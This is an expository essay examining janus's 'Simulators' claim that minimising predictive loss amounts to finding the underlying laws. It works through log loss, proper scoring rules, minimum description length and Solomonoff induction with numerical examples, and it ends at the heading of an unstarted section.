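# Can minimising predictive loss reveal the underlying laws? Loss, simulation and irreducible noise

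## The argument that finding the laws and minimising loss are one task

A predictive model takes a record of what has happened and gives a probability to each thing that could happen next. Training adjusts the model to give more probability to what did happen, and a score called the predictive loss measures how far it still falls short. In September 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus published "Simulators", an essay about such models, chiefly those that learn from text. In a short passage called "Solving for physics", janus writes, "Guessing the right theory of physics is equivalent to minimizing predictive loss." If janus is right, a system that only predicts, and does so as well as possible, has found the laws behind its data.

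Janus studied optics as an amateur before turning to language models. In *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, the introduction to a printed collection of janus's posts, a former housemate recalls that janus was working out the mathematics of interference patterns in light until the summer of 2020. Then an old school friend showed janus GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model, and janus spent hundreds of hours generating text with it.

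### Predicting, scoring and simulating

A language model is a predictive model for text that gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the words "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next word, 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that passes each token through a column of layers and uses information from the tokens before it.

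The usual score is log loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. If the text goes on with "all", the loss is −log₂ 0.44, about 1.18 bits. If it goes on with "that", the loss is −log₂ 0.08, about 3.64 bits. A model that had been certain of the right word would lose nothing, and one that had ruled it out would lose infinitely much. Losses add along a text because probabilities multiply: in the same example "the" has a probability of 0.77 after "all" and costs another 0.38 bits, so the two words together cost 1.56. For a text of T tokens, where q stands for the model's probabilities, the average loss is

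L = −(1/T) Σ log₂ q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states or symbols, such as a planet's nightly positions or the words of a text. A rollout is a simulated trajectory. To generate one, a program draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats with the longer text. Jan Hendrik Kirchner formalised this loop in *Simulators seminar sequence 2 semiotic physics*, a follow-up to the essay. A transition rule θ turns any sequence s into probabilities for the next token, a sampling procedure φ uses them to pick one token, and an evolution operator ψ appends it, so that ψ(s) = sφ(s). The trained network supplies only θ, and applying ψ repeatedly produces the text a user reads.

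Training uses only recorded text, with no rollouts. The model predicts each next token as a separate problem, given the true tokens before it, so a sentence of five one-token words gives four predictions.

### The argument step by step

Put in order, janus's reasoning runs as follows.

1. The laws of physics stay fixed, and every trajectory is a sample of what they produce from some starting condition.
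2. Anyone with unlimited trajectories from every possible starting condition could recover the laws by counting how often each outcome followed.
3. Where the outcomes show regularities, a law states the same information as the counts in much less space.
4. Guessing the right theory is equivalent to minimising predictive loss.
5. Any uncertainty that neither more observation nor more thinking can reduce is chance in the laws themselves or, equivalently, the influence of hidden variables that nobody could ever know.
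6. A wrong theory still allows its holder to compute simulations from any starting condition, but they depart systematically from reality.

The counting in the first two steps needs no insight. In situation x, the laws give outcome y a probability p(y | x). An observer who has seen x N times, and seen y follow n of those times, estimates p(y | x) as n/N, which approaches the true value as N grows. Janus compares this to an n-gram model, a table that predicts each word from the few words before it, but using as many preceding words as necessary.

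The problem with the table is its size. In Conway's Game of Life, one of janus's examples, each cell in a grid is live or dead, and all the cells change together by a fixed rule. A ten-by-ten board has 2¹⁰⁰ configurations, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and the table needs a row for each. The rule fits in one sentence: a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are.

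Log loss is directly connected with brevity, though more narrowly than this example suggests. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains how a coder can use a model's probabilities to turn a text into a string of bits, from which the same model can be used to recover the text exactly. The string is almost exactly as long as the model's total loss on the text, so training a model to lower its loss also trains it to produce shorter encodings. But the string does not include the model. Llama 2, a language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), shrank a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9 per cent of its size. When Delétang and colleagues added two bytes for each parameter, the total was about fourteen times the original size. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), a method for comparing language models by how well they compress,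 also leaves the space needed to store the parameters out of its score.

So predictive loss does not measure how short a law is. The giant table and the one-sentence rule make the same predictions for the Game of Life, so they have the same loss. A preference for the rule has to come from elsewhere, such as the learner's inductive bias, which is its tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well.

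Janus states the equivalence between theory and loss without deriving it. A footnote gives the basis, which is that log loss is a proper scoring rule, so a predictor does best on average by reporting the true probabilities. *Test-Time Steering for Lossless Text Compression via Weighted Product of Experts* (2025) gives the same result for codes, whose expected length is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones. These results establish where the minimum lies but do not show how close a particular network will get to it. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) notes that the known correspondences between prediction and compression do not yet yield guarantees for concrete large language models.

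Even at the minimum, some loss usually remains. The loss on a fair coin toss is one bit, since −log₂ 0.5 = 1, even for a predictor that knows the coin is fair. Janus treats pure chance and unknowable hidden variables as two descriptions of this remainder, and they are equivalent as far as loss is concerned, because both leave the predictor with the same probabilities. The claim depends on how thoroughly the predictor has looked. An ordinary coin obeys mechanics, and someone who filmed the thumb and measured the spin might well get the loss below one bit. The remainder is due to the laws themselves only once observation and thought are both exhausted, and no actual predictor gets that far.

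Even a wrong theory can be run forward, because any rule that gives probabilities for the next state can be. Kirchner had a language model produce coin tosses as a string of 1s and 0s. Once the model had given the same symbol four or five times in a row, it kept giving that symbol with high probability. These are good simulations of a peculiar coin, but compared with an ordinary coin they err consistently towards repetition.

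Janus also concludes that training on predictive loss pushes a model towards rollouts indistinguishable from the training data. ryan_greenblatt (2023), in *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*, accepts this only for a model with exactly the minimum loss. Suppose we add a token that never occurs in real text to a language model's vocabulary, and the model gives it a probability of 1 per cent at every step. The loss rises by −log₂ 0.99, less than 0.015 bits a token. Yet a rollout of 1,000 tokens will contain the impossible token with a probability of 0.99996, and after its first appearance the model could generate anything without affecting its loss. A model can therefore be close to the minimum loss and still fail completely at simulation, which makes the argument much weaker for real models than for the ideal one.

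### Why an essay on language models turned to physics

Janus thought the existing vocabulary fitted GPT badly. Writers on AI safety tended to picture an agent with goals, and engineers tested the model as if it were an oracle meant to answer correctly. But GPT will continue a lie as readily as a lecture, and it can write several characters with opposed aims into one scene.

Janus used physics to distinguish a law from the things that obey it. The laws of physics govern every movement of a student's pen, but when the student fails an exam, we attribute the failure to the student. Similarly, janus argued, a foolish answer from GPT may belong to the character that a particular prompt started. Janus calls the rule the simulator and the characters and processes it generates simulacra. The comparison also extends to new situations. Physical laws cover situations that have never arisen, and a model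 that had learned the rule behind its texts could continue texts that nobody has written.

The laws in question are laws of text, which janus signals by writing of "(semantic) physics". In *A note on semiotic physics*, metasemi stresses that the relation to real physics is only an analogy, with tokens playing the part of elementary particles. Text contains Harry Potter's spells as well as the engineering of suspension bridges, and a good predictor of text has to handle both. Metasemi also points out that quantum mechanics uses a compact equation to transform an enormous state, while a language model uses an enormous network to transform a state of a few pages, so nobody should expect a one-line formula for what the network does. This somewhat weakens the analogy, because the argument relies on the laws being short.

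Janus's essay is about what are now called base models, which learn from prediction alone. Companies turn them into chatbots with further training that rewards helpful behaviour, and the equivalence between finding the laws and minimising predictive loss does not carry over to that stage.

### The caveats in the essay

Janus closes the passage with questions left open, and two of them bear directly on the argument. One concerns conditions missing from the data. A physicist's starting condition is supposed to fix everything that matters, while a page of text leaves out nearly everything about the person who wrote it. ryan_greenblatt works through a prompt in which a newspaper reports that the American senator John McCain was seen tending bar in a seedy nightclub. After some quick samples he judged that an OpenAI model was about 90 per cent sure that the piece came from *The Onion*, a satirical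 newspaper. It could hardly have known which of the paper's writers was responsible. If z stands for the unseen source, the best available prediction is an average over sources,

p(next | text) = Σ p(z | text) · p(next | text, z),

where the sum runs over every possible z. Minimising loss leads to this average. It need not match what any single author, or any single simulated world, would have produced.

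The other caveat is that several laws may predict a limited set of training data equally well but disagree elsewhere. For example, the rule that a pendulum's period does not depend on the width of its swing is off by only about 0.05 per cent for swings of 5 degrees to either side, but by 18 per cent for swings of 90 degrees. A learner with rough measurements of narrow swings cannot tell this rule from the correct one. Janus avoids this problem in the counting argument by assuming that the data include trajectories from every possible condition, which no real dataset does.

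### Three meanings of "the right theory"

The equivalence is easier or harder to believe depending on what counts as guessing the right theory, and the passage moves between three meanings.

In the weakest sense, a theory is right if it gives the right probabilities, meaning that q(y | x) = p(y | x) for every situation x in the training distribution (the range of situations the data came from). Counting achieves this, and so does the giant table for the Game of Life. Log loss measures exactly this match, so in this sense it is mathematically true that finding the laws and minimising loss are one task.

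A theory can also be right about the mechanism. A program that counts each cell's live neighbours and then applies the rule works the way the Game of Life does, and the table doesn't, although no test on the boards the table covers could distinguish them. Janus needs this stronger sense when they write that training gives models an incentive to "reverse-engineer" the physics of their data. A predictor with the right mechanism has a world model, which is an internal account of the states and rules behind the data. It could also predict an 11-by-11 board, for which the table has no rows. The definition of log loss doesn't require a world model. Whether training produces one depends on the learner and the data, and researchers can find out only by examining trained models.

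Physicists generally expect more from a theory than either of these. They want one that a person can state, explain and reason with, and janus is referring to theories of this sort when remarking that all human knowledge of physical law comes from observed trajectories. A network might count neighbours without error but spread the count across a million parameters, so that people who inspected it might not understand how it worked until somebody found the rule and wrote it down. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes a different claim, that predicting the next token well requires the model itself to understand the reality behind the text.

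## Why the true probabilities give the lowest loss

If guessing the right theory only means getting the probabilities right, then a theorem with a short proof shows that it is equivalent to minimising loss. Suppose a particle goes left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3 on each release, and a model assigns its own probabilities to the two outcomes. The model's loss on a single release depends partly on chance, so the theorem is about the expected loss, which is the average over endlessly many releases.

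Let p(y) be the true probability of outcome y and q(y) the model's. Outcome y happens in a fraction p(y) of releases and costs −log₂ q(y) each time, so the expected loss is

L(p, q) = −Σ p(y) log₂ q(y).

### Splitting the loss in two

Since log q equals log p minus log(p/q), the sum separates:

L(p, q) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) + Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y)/q(y)].

The first part is the entropy of the source, H(p), which is the average loss of a predictor that knows the true probabilities. It doesn't depend on the model's probabilities, so training can't change it. The second part is the excess loss from predicting with q when the true probabilities are p. This is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, written D(p‖q).

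It isn't obvious that the excess can never be negative, because some of its terms can be. Whenever the model gives an outcome more than its true probability, the logarithm of p/q is below zero. The proof needs one fact about natural logarithms: ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. (The graph of ln t bends downwards, and the straight line t − 1 touches it at t = 1 and stays above it everywhere else.) Put t = q(y)/p(y), multiply by p(y), and add up over the outcomes that can happen:

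Σ p(y) ln [q(y)/p(y)] ≤ Σ q(y) − Σ p(y) ≤ 1 − 1 = 0.

The left-hand side is the excess loss with its sign reversed, in units of natural logarithms, so the excess is at least zero. The excess is zero only if q(y) equals p(y) for every outcome that can happen, which leaves no probability for any other outcome. This is Gibbs' inequality, named after the physicist J. Willard Gibbs.

For the particle, three models compare as follows, in bits.

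| Model's probability of left | Loss if left | Loss if right | Expected loss | Irreducible part | Excess part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (the true law) | 0.515 | 1.737 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| 0.9 | 0.152 | 3.322 | 1.103 | 0.881 | 0.222 |

The irreducible part is the same in every row because it depends only on how the particle behaves. It is irreducible for a predictor that knows nothing else about each release. The 0.9 model has a lower loss than the true law on the seven releases out of ten when the particle goes left, by 0.363 bits each time. When the particle goes right, the model's loss is 1.585 bits higher, which is enough to make its average loss higher than the true law's. A model certain of left would have an even lower loss on most releases, but its expected loss would be infinite because the particle sometimes goes right.

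A small excess also guarantees that the probabilities are nearly right. By Pinsker's inequality, if the excess is D bits, the model's probability for any event is wrong by at most √(D ln 2 / 2). An excess of 0.119 bits limits the error to 0.203, and the 0.5 model's actual error is 0.2. With an excess of 0.01 bits, the limit is about 0.06. The limit applies to a single prediction, and small errors can still build up over a long simulation.

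In practice, we can't tell from a measured loss alone how much of it is irreducible and how much is excess. A model that always gives 0.5 scores 1 bit both on this particle, where it is wrong, and on a fair coin, where it is perfect. To compute the excess we would need the entropy, and to compute the entropy from its definition we would need the probabilities we are looking for. Weather forecasters have a similar problem. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn against comparing scores from different places or seasons, because some weather is harder to predict. On the same set of cases, though, the irreducible part is the same for all models, so a difference in expected loss is a difference in excess.

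### Strictly proper scoring rules

Log loss is one of many scoring rules whose average is lowest when the forecast matches the true probabilities. Gneiting and Raftery (2007) give a general definition of such rules. They treat a score as a reward to maximise, but the definition also works for losses. Let S(q, y) be the loss for forecast q when y happens, and let S(q; p) be its average when the true probabilities are p. The rule is proper if S(p; p) ≤ S(q; p) for every p and q, so that no forecast does better on average than the true one. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when q = p. If a rule is proper but not strictly proper, a wrong forecast can do as well on average as the true one.

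Counting mistakes is an example of such a rule. Suppose a model loses one point whenever the outcome to which it assigns the higher probability fails to happen. Any model that gives left a probability above 0.5 will lose 0.3 points per release on average, whether that probability is 0.51, 0.7 or 0.99. The true law ties with all these other models for the lowest loss, so the score can't be used to identify it.

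A graph of expected loss against p, the true probability of left, shows why log loss is lowest when the forecast equals p. The expected loss of forecasting p itself is the entropy, an arch that rises from zero at p = 0 to one bit at p = 0.5 and falls back to zero at p = 1. The expected loss of a model that always gives left a probability of 0.9 is 0.152p + 3.322(1 − p), a straight line that touches the arch at p = 0.9 and lies above it everywhere else. At p = 0.7 the line is 0.222 bits above the arch, which is the model's excess loss. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, under some technical conditions, every strictly proper score has this geometry, with a curve that has no straight segments. When we count mistakes instead, the curve is two straight lines that meet at a peak, and all forecasts that favour left share one of those lines, so they have the same expected loss.

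The division into entropy and excess is general too. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) defines a generalised entropy and a divergence for any proper score, and the expected loss is their sum. In the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, the loss on a yes-or-no event is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) notes that its divergence is (q − p)². The true law for the particle has a Brier score of 0.21, while the 0.5 and 0.9 models both score 0.25. Log loss puts the 0.5 model clearly ahead of the 0.9 model, so two strictly proper scores can share the same best forecast but rank the others differently.

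Some scores that look sensible are not highest when a model gives the true probabilities. Suppose we score a model by the probability it gave to what happened, without taking the logarithm. A model that gives left its true probability of 0.7 scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 per release on average, but one that is certain of left scores 0.7. Gneiting and Raftery tested the equivalent score for continuous quantities on 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, made 48 hours ahead in the first half of 2000. Each forecast consisted of five runs of a weather model from different starting conditions. The average of the five runs had a typical error of 3.30 millibars, but the typical spread between runs was only 2.13, so a forecast needed a wider range than that of the runs to reflect the actual uncertainty.

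Gneiting and Raftery turned each forecast into a bell curve centred on the average of the runs, with a standard deviation of r times their spread. Under four proper scores, the best value of r was between 1.62 and 2.41, with log loss giving the highest value. Under the plain-probability score it was 0.05, which implies an uncertainty of about a tenth of a millibar in forecasts that were typically wrong by more than three. The best r differed among the proper scores, which is consistent with the theorem if none of the bell curves was the true distribution. They attribute the high value under log loss to its heavy penalty for improbable events. In some cases the five runs almost coincided, so without a large r the bell curve would have made the actual pressure nearly impossible.

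### Squared error and the average outcome

Many models of physical quantities predict a single number instead of a set of probabilities, and their usual loss is squared error. If the model predicts m and the outcome is y, the loss is (y − m)². Let μ be the average outcome. Expanding the square gives

E[(y − m)²] = Var(y) + (μ − m)²,

where E means the average over outcomes and Var(y) is the variance, the average squared distance of the outcomes from μ. This again has a part that the model can't change and a part that is never negative. But the second part disappears when m equals the average, and the rest of the distribution makes no difference to where the minimum lies.

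Suppose that our particle lands one metre to the left of its starting point, at −1, with probability 0.7, or one metre to the right, at +1, with probability 0.3. The average landing place is 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × (+1) = −0.4. A model that predicts −0.4 has an expected squared error of 0.84, the lowest possible, while a model that predicts −1 has an expected squared error of 1.2. So the best prediction under squared error is a place where the particle never lands, and the second step of a rollout would start from there. A particle that landed at −0.4 every time would lead to the same prediction.

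Squared error and the Brier score use the same arithmetic on different targets. The Brier score compares a probability with a 0 or a 1, and their average is the probability of the event. If we code left as 1 and right as 0, the best prediction under squared error is 0.7, the probability of left, which describes the particle completely.

Log loss doesn't automatically avoid the false average either. Suppose a model can express its forecast only as a bell curve of fixed width σ centred on m. Its log loss in nats is then a constant plus (y − m)²/(2σ²), so minimising it is the same as minimising squared error, and the curve peaks at −0.4. To do better, the model must be able to express a forecast with two peaks. A language model can do this when a sentence could equally well continue with "yes" or "no", by giving half the probability to each and none to a compromise between them.

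### The conditions on the result

So far the particle has been in one situation, and a law covers many. If π(x) is the share of the data that comes from situation x, the expected loss becomes

L = Σ π(x) [H(p(·|x)) + D(p(·|x)‖q(·|x))],

with the sum taken over situations. Because no excess is negative, an error in one situation can't cancel an error in another. The total therefore reaches its minimum only when the model's probabilities are right in every situation that occurs in the data. For a language model, x is all the text so far.

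How often each situation occurs in the data matters a great deal when a model is only close to the minimum loss. For example, a magnet might be switched on for one release in a hundred, lowering the probability that the particle goes left from 0.7 to 0.3. A model that ignores the magnet has an excess loss of 0.489 bits on those releases, but this adds less than 0.005 bits to its average loss. If the magnet was never on in the data, the model's prediction for that case doesn't affect its loss.

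The formula also does not depend on how the model arrives at its probabilities. As with the table and the rule for the Game of Life, a program that stores the number 0.7 has the same expected loss as one that calculates it from the particle's collisions.

The true model also has to be among those that training can choose from. A model with one adjustable number can't respond to the magnet, so its loss is lowest when that number is 0.696, the average of 0.7 and 0.3 weighted by how often each applies. That number is wrong whether the magnet is on or off. But for transformers, Kim, de Wynter and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace*, prove that for texts of limited length some setting of the parameters brings the excess loss below any chosen positive level. Their proof assumes that a sufficiently expressive transformer can approximate the true probabilities,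 so it mainly shows that getting close to those probabilities also brings the loss close to its minimum. It doesn't show that a network of a given size has such a setting, or that training would find it.

The expected loss is an average over the true probabilities, but training can use only recorded outcomes. *The geometry of proper scoring rules* shows that minimising the loss on those outcomes means minimising the divergence from their frequencies. If the particle goes left in eight of ten releases, a model that gives left a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.722 bits on that record, compared with 0.759 for the true law. On new releases, the true law has the lower expected loss, at 0.881 bits compared with 0.922. Gneiting and Raftery note that the best-scoring model approaches the true one as the record grows without limit, provided that the true one is among the candidates.

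## How a law can be learned from finite data

In janus's counting argument, an observer with unlimited trajectories recovers the laws by counting what follows each situation. An observer who only counts learns almost nothing about most situations from a limited record, even when the system is small.

### What counting costs

Suppose that 20 switches control a lamp. A table of the lamp's behaviour needs one row for each of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible settings. If the lamp responds partly at random, one observation per row isn't enough to estimate the probability that it lights. Even with 100 observations, the estimate of a probability near one half has a typical error of 0.05. Observing every row 100 times takes about 105 million observations, or more than three years at one a second, and each further switch doubles the time.

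This assumes that all settings come up equally often. If each switch is on only a tenth of the time, the setting with all 20 on comes up once in 10²⁰ observations. Rows with few observations can also make the log loss infinite. An observer who has seen a row three times, with the lamp lit each time, will estimate the probability of darkness as zero, and the loss will be infinite if the lamp ever stays dark in that row. Li and Teng (2026) point out in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that, for this reason, a predictor learned from finitely many sequences can have infinite expected excess loss.

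Observations along one trajectory also carry less information than the same number of independent observations, because each state resembles the one before. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran, 2026) derives a bound on the gap between a model's loss on its training data and its loss on new data. The bound falls with the inverse square root of the number of observations and grows with the square root of a quantity that measures how slowly the influence of past states fades. If that quantity is 100 times larger, the same bound requires 100 times as many observations. In the paper's experiments on short stories, models that used more of the preceding text had lower losses on both training and new stories, but the training loss usually fell further.

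Now suppose that the lamp lights exactly when two of the switches are both on, and that the observer knows this but not which two. There are 190 possible pairs. A random setting of the switches rules out each wrong pair with probability at least one quarter, and after 30 random settings the chance that any wrong pair still fits is below 1 per cent. The observer can then predict the lamp in all 1,048,576 settings after seeing at most 30 of them.

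The rule lets the observer predict unseen cases from seen ones, which the table can't do. But the observer learned this quickly by assuming in advance that the lamp followed one of 190 rules, when there are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ ways to fill in the table. Without some such assumption, the observer could infer nothing about the other rows from the 30 observations.

### Weighing a law against its errors

We rarely know in advance that the truth is one of 190 rules, and a longer list will contain complicated rules that fit any record perfectly. Minimum description length, a method developed by the information theorist Jorma Rissanen, deals with this by charging for the rule as well as for its errors. In its simplest form, the two-part code, the observer first writes down a law in bits and then writes down the data using the law's probabilities. The best law is the one with the smallest total:

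total length = bits for the law + bits for the data given the law.

The second term is the law's total log loss on the data. The first term is what predictive loss leaves out.

For example, suppose we have 1,000 records of the angle of Mars around the Sun, each given to the nearest arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree). There are 21,600 possible angles, so listing one takes 14.4 bits. Suppose the measurements have a typical error of 2 arcminutes, roughly the accuracy of the observations Johannes Kepler used. Kepler's law puts Mars on an ellipse and fixes how its speed varies. We allow 600 bits to state this law with its numbers for Mars, and 300 bits for a simpler law in which Mars moves around a circle at constant speed. An overfitted curve adds 100 wiggles to the ellipse, at 10 bits each, to follow the measurement errors.

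| Description | Bits for the law | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 14,400 | 0 | 14,400 |
| Circle at constant speed | 300 | 10,900 | 11,200 |
| Kepler's ellipse | 600 | 3,050 | 3,650 |
| Ellipse with 100 wiggles | 1,600 | 2,970 | 4,570 |

The circle is the shortest law, but it is wrong by up to 10.7 degrees, and correcting its errors takes nearly 11 bits per record. The ellipse leaves only the measurement errors, which take about 3 bits each to correct. Describing the wiggles takes 1,000 bits and shortens the corrections by only about 80 bits in total, because 100 adjustable numbers can fit only about a tenth of the variance of 1,000 random errors. Judged only by loss on the recorded data, the lookup table would rank first and the wiggly curve second, but the table has no entry for tomorrow and the wiggles make predictions of new positions slightly worse.

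The ellipse gives a shorter total description than the table only when there is enough data. It saves 11.35 bits per record, so it takes 53 records to offset its 600 bits. The length of a law also depends on the language used to state it. In a language with no word for an ellipse, the law would take more bits to state, and it would take more records to offset them.

Sterkenburg notes in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016) that Rissanen took inspiration from a more general theory, in which the law can be any computer program. Rissanen had to change nearly everything about that theory to make it usable, but its general form provides a guarantee about learning.

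### Solomonoff's guarantee

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of that theory, proposed in 1964 a way to predict without choosing a single law. The predictor gives each candidate law a weight and predicts with the weighted average of the probabilities the laws assign. After each observation, it multiplies each law's weight by the probability that law had assigned to what happened, and rescales the weights to add up to one.

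A law's starting weight is 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that law. If no program is the beginning of another, these weights add up to at most one, so they can serve as probabilities.

Let μ(x) be the probability that the true law gives to a whole sequence of observations x, and let ξ(x) be the probability that the weighted average, or mixture, gives to it. The mixture is a sum over all the candidates, and no term in the sum is negative, so it is at least as large as the true law's own term:

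ξ(x) ≥ 2⁻ᴷ μ(x).

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K.

The left-hand side is the mixture's total loss on the sequence, and −log₂ μ(x) is the true law's. So the mixture's total loss exceeds the true law's by at most K bits on every possible sequence, however long. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives this proof for any list of candidates and any positive weights.

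If the true law takes 1,000 bits to write down, then after a million observations the mixture's average excess loss is at most 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.001 bits. The excess is expected to be above 0.1 bits on at most 10,000 observations, or 1 per cent of the total. If the law is deterministic, the bound also limits mistakes, because the mixture loses more than one bit each time it gives the actual outcome a probability below one half. This can happen fewer than 1,000 times. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* likewise finds that the number of errors on a deterministic sequence is on the order of the sequence's complexity.

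Under these weights, a complicated true law can overtake a simple false one given enough data. Suppose the true law takes 1,000 bits and a false rival takes 10, so the rival starts 990 bits ahead. Suppose also that the true law's loss is lower by an average of 0.119 bits per observation, the gap found earlier between the particle's true law and a model that gave even odds. The true law will then draw level after about 8,300 observations.

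The bound does not restrict when the losses occur. A law might include a clause that first takes effect after a billion observations, and the mixture could then lose many bits at once. The bound is also useful only when the record is much longer than the shortest statement of the law. For example, a table for the lamp with an arbitrary entry in each row takes about a million bits to write down, so the bound allows the mixture to lose about a million bits before it has learned the table.

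### The need for unlimited computation

Solomonoff's guarantee covers any law whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. We don't know whether all of nature's laws are of this kind, and Sterkenburg sees little reason to assume that the world is limited to what we can calculate.

The greater difficulty is that no program can compute Solomonoff's predictor. Sterkenburg shows this with an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence of 0s and 1s by running the predictor at each step and choosing a symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence therefore follows a computable law. The predictor loses at least one bit at every step, while the law loses nothing, so no computable predictor can have Solomonoff's guarantee for all computable laws. A program can produce ever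 better approximations of Solomonoff's probabilities, but nobody can tell how close it has come.

Real predictors can only approximate the mixture. Li and Teng examine what happens to the guarantee if a model's expected excess loss compared with the mixture is at most η bits over the whole sequence, when the mixture itself generates the data. For a law with weight 2⁻ᴷ, the bound on the model's total excess loss becomes a constant times

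K + η · 2ᴷ.

The second term can be enormous. With K = 1,000 and η = 0.001, it is about 10²⁹⁸, so the guarantee is worthless for any particular law of that complexity. Li and Teng prove that this failure can actually happen and is not just a weakness of the bound. They take an opening sequence that one particular law always produces but that has only a very small probability, q, under the mixture. They then alter the model so that it predicts the next N symbols after this opening by tossing a fair coin. This adds at most qN bits to the model's expected loss, because the opening is so rare under the mixture. If q is one in a million, 10,000 coin tosses add at most 0.01 bits. Under that particular law, though, the opening always occurs, and all 10,000 predictions are worthless.

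The error is much smaller on average. When Li and Teng weight the laws by how often they occur in training, the approximation adds only a constant times η to the average squared error. If some laws become more common after training, by a factor of at most C, the bound on this average error grows to a constant times log C + Cη. So a model with a low average loss has probably learned the common laws in its data well, but the low average is poor evidence that it has learned any particular rare one.

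### Does the guarantee favour simple laws?

Solomonoff's predictor gives more weight to shorter programs, and it provably converges on the truth. Sterkenburg argues that it is circular to conclude from this that preferring simple theories leads to the truth. That conclusion would justify Occam's razor, the principle that we should choose the simplest theory that fits.

His argument rests on a theorem that Solomonoff's predictors are exactly the mixtures over all laws that a program can approximate from below, with any positive weights that a program can also approximate in this way. The assumption that the true law is one of these laws is therefore what makes the predictors a distinctive class. The proof of convergence makes the same assumption, so it shows only that predictors which assume such a law will succeed if there is one. The derivation above also works for any positive weights.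 If we gave a law with a million-bit program a weight of one half, the mixture's total loss would exceed that law's by at most one bit.

The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. Translating a program from one language into another adds a fixed number of bits, which matters less as the data grow. But that number can be as large as we like, and for any finite record somebody could design a language in which the record has a very short program. Sterkenburg concludes that it would take a separate argument to show that one language measures real simplicity.

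I find no answer to this objection in the bound, which is tighter for a law given more weight, whatever the reason for that weight. There is still a practical reason to consider few laws at once. Thirty observations were enough to pick one of 190 candidate pairs of switches, and a longer list would have needed more. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, defends a limited preference for simplicity on similar grounds, as a means to an end and relative to a chosen set of models. This argument doesn't show that the set contains the true law.

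### When predictions merge

Solomonoff's bound concerns one prediction at a time, but a simulation needs a whole series of them. In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem that covers entire futures. It applies to any predictor that gives a positive probability to every event that has a positive probability under the true law. As observations accumulate, the largest difference between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones, across all future events, however distant, shrinks towards zero with probability one.

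A mixture that includes the true law always meets this condition, because it gives every event at least its true probability multiplied by the law's weight in the mixture. Solomonoff's predictor therefore converges even when it predicts infinitely far ahead, provided the true law is computable, as *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains. So the ideal predictor's small single-step errors eventually stop adding up to large errors in long rollouts.

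The condition can fail even when forecasts of the next observation converge to the true probability. Suppose an observer of a fair coin starts by treating every possible bias between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The observer's probability for heads on the next toss approaches one half. But a fair coin's share of heads is certain to settle at exactly one half, and the observer always gives that event zero probability, so the observer's forecasts of the whole future never merge with the true probabilities.

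As Sterkenburg notes, the theorem also sets no limit on how long the forecasts take to agree. It applies only to the future of the sequence the observer has been watching, so a predictor could forecast one planet's motion perfectly from now on and still be wrong about a planet that started somewhere else. The law janus wanted would work from any starting condition.

### When every candidate is wrong

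So far we have assumed that the true law is among the candidates. If it isn't, a learner with enough data will generally settle on the candidate with the least KL divergence from the true law.

For example, suppose a learner's only candidates for the probability that the particle goes left are 0.5 and 0.9, when the true value is again 0.7. Their excess losses are 0.119 and 0.222 bits per release, a difference of about 0.103 bits. If the two candidates start with equal weights, the weight on 0.5 is typically about 1,260 times the weight on 0.9 after 100 releases, and about 10³¹ times after 1,000. The learner becomes practically certain of a false law only because the other candidate is worse.

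The closest candidate can also depend on which situations the data cover. In the earlier example of a magnet that changed the particle's behaviour, the best single probability was 0.696 when the magnet was on for one release in a hundred. If it had been on for half of the releases, the best would have been 0.5. A true law would not change with the experimenter's schedule, so such a change can reveal that a law is wrong.

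A mixture can predict well without containing the true law, as long as one of its candidates is close enough. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of a coin whose probability of heads is a number that no program can compute. Solomonoff's mixture doesn't contain the true law for this coin, but it contains laws whose probability of heads matches the first 20 binary digits of that number. If the coin is close to fair, such a law has an excess loss of less than a hundred-thousandth of a bit over a million tosses. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) proves that a mixture's loss exceeds that of any of its candidates by at most a constant, whatever produced the data. The constant is again minus the logarithm of the candidate's weight. We therefore can't tell from low loss alone whether a mixture contains the true law or only a close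 one.

### A falling apple

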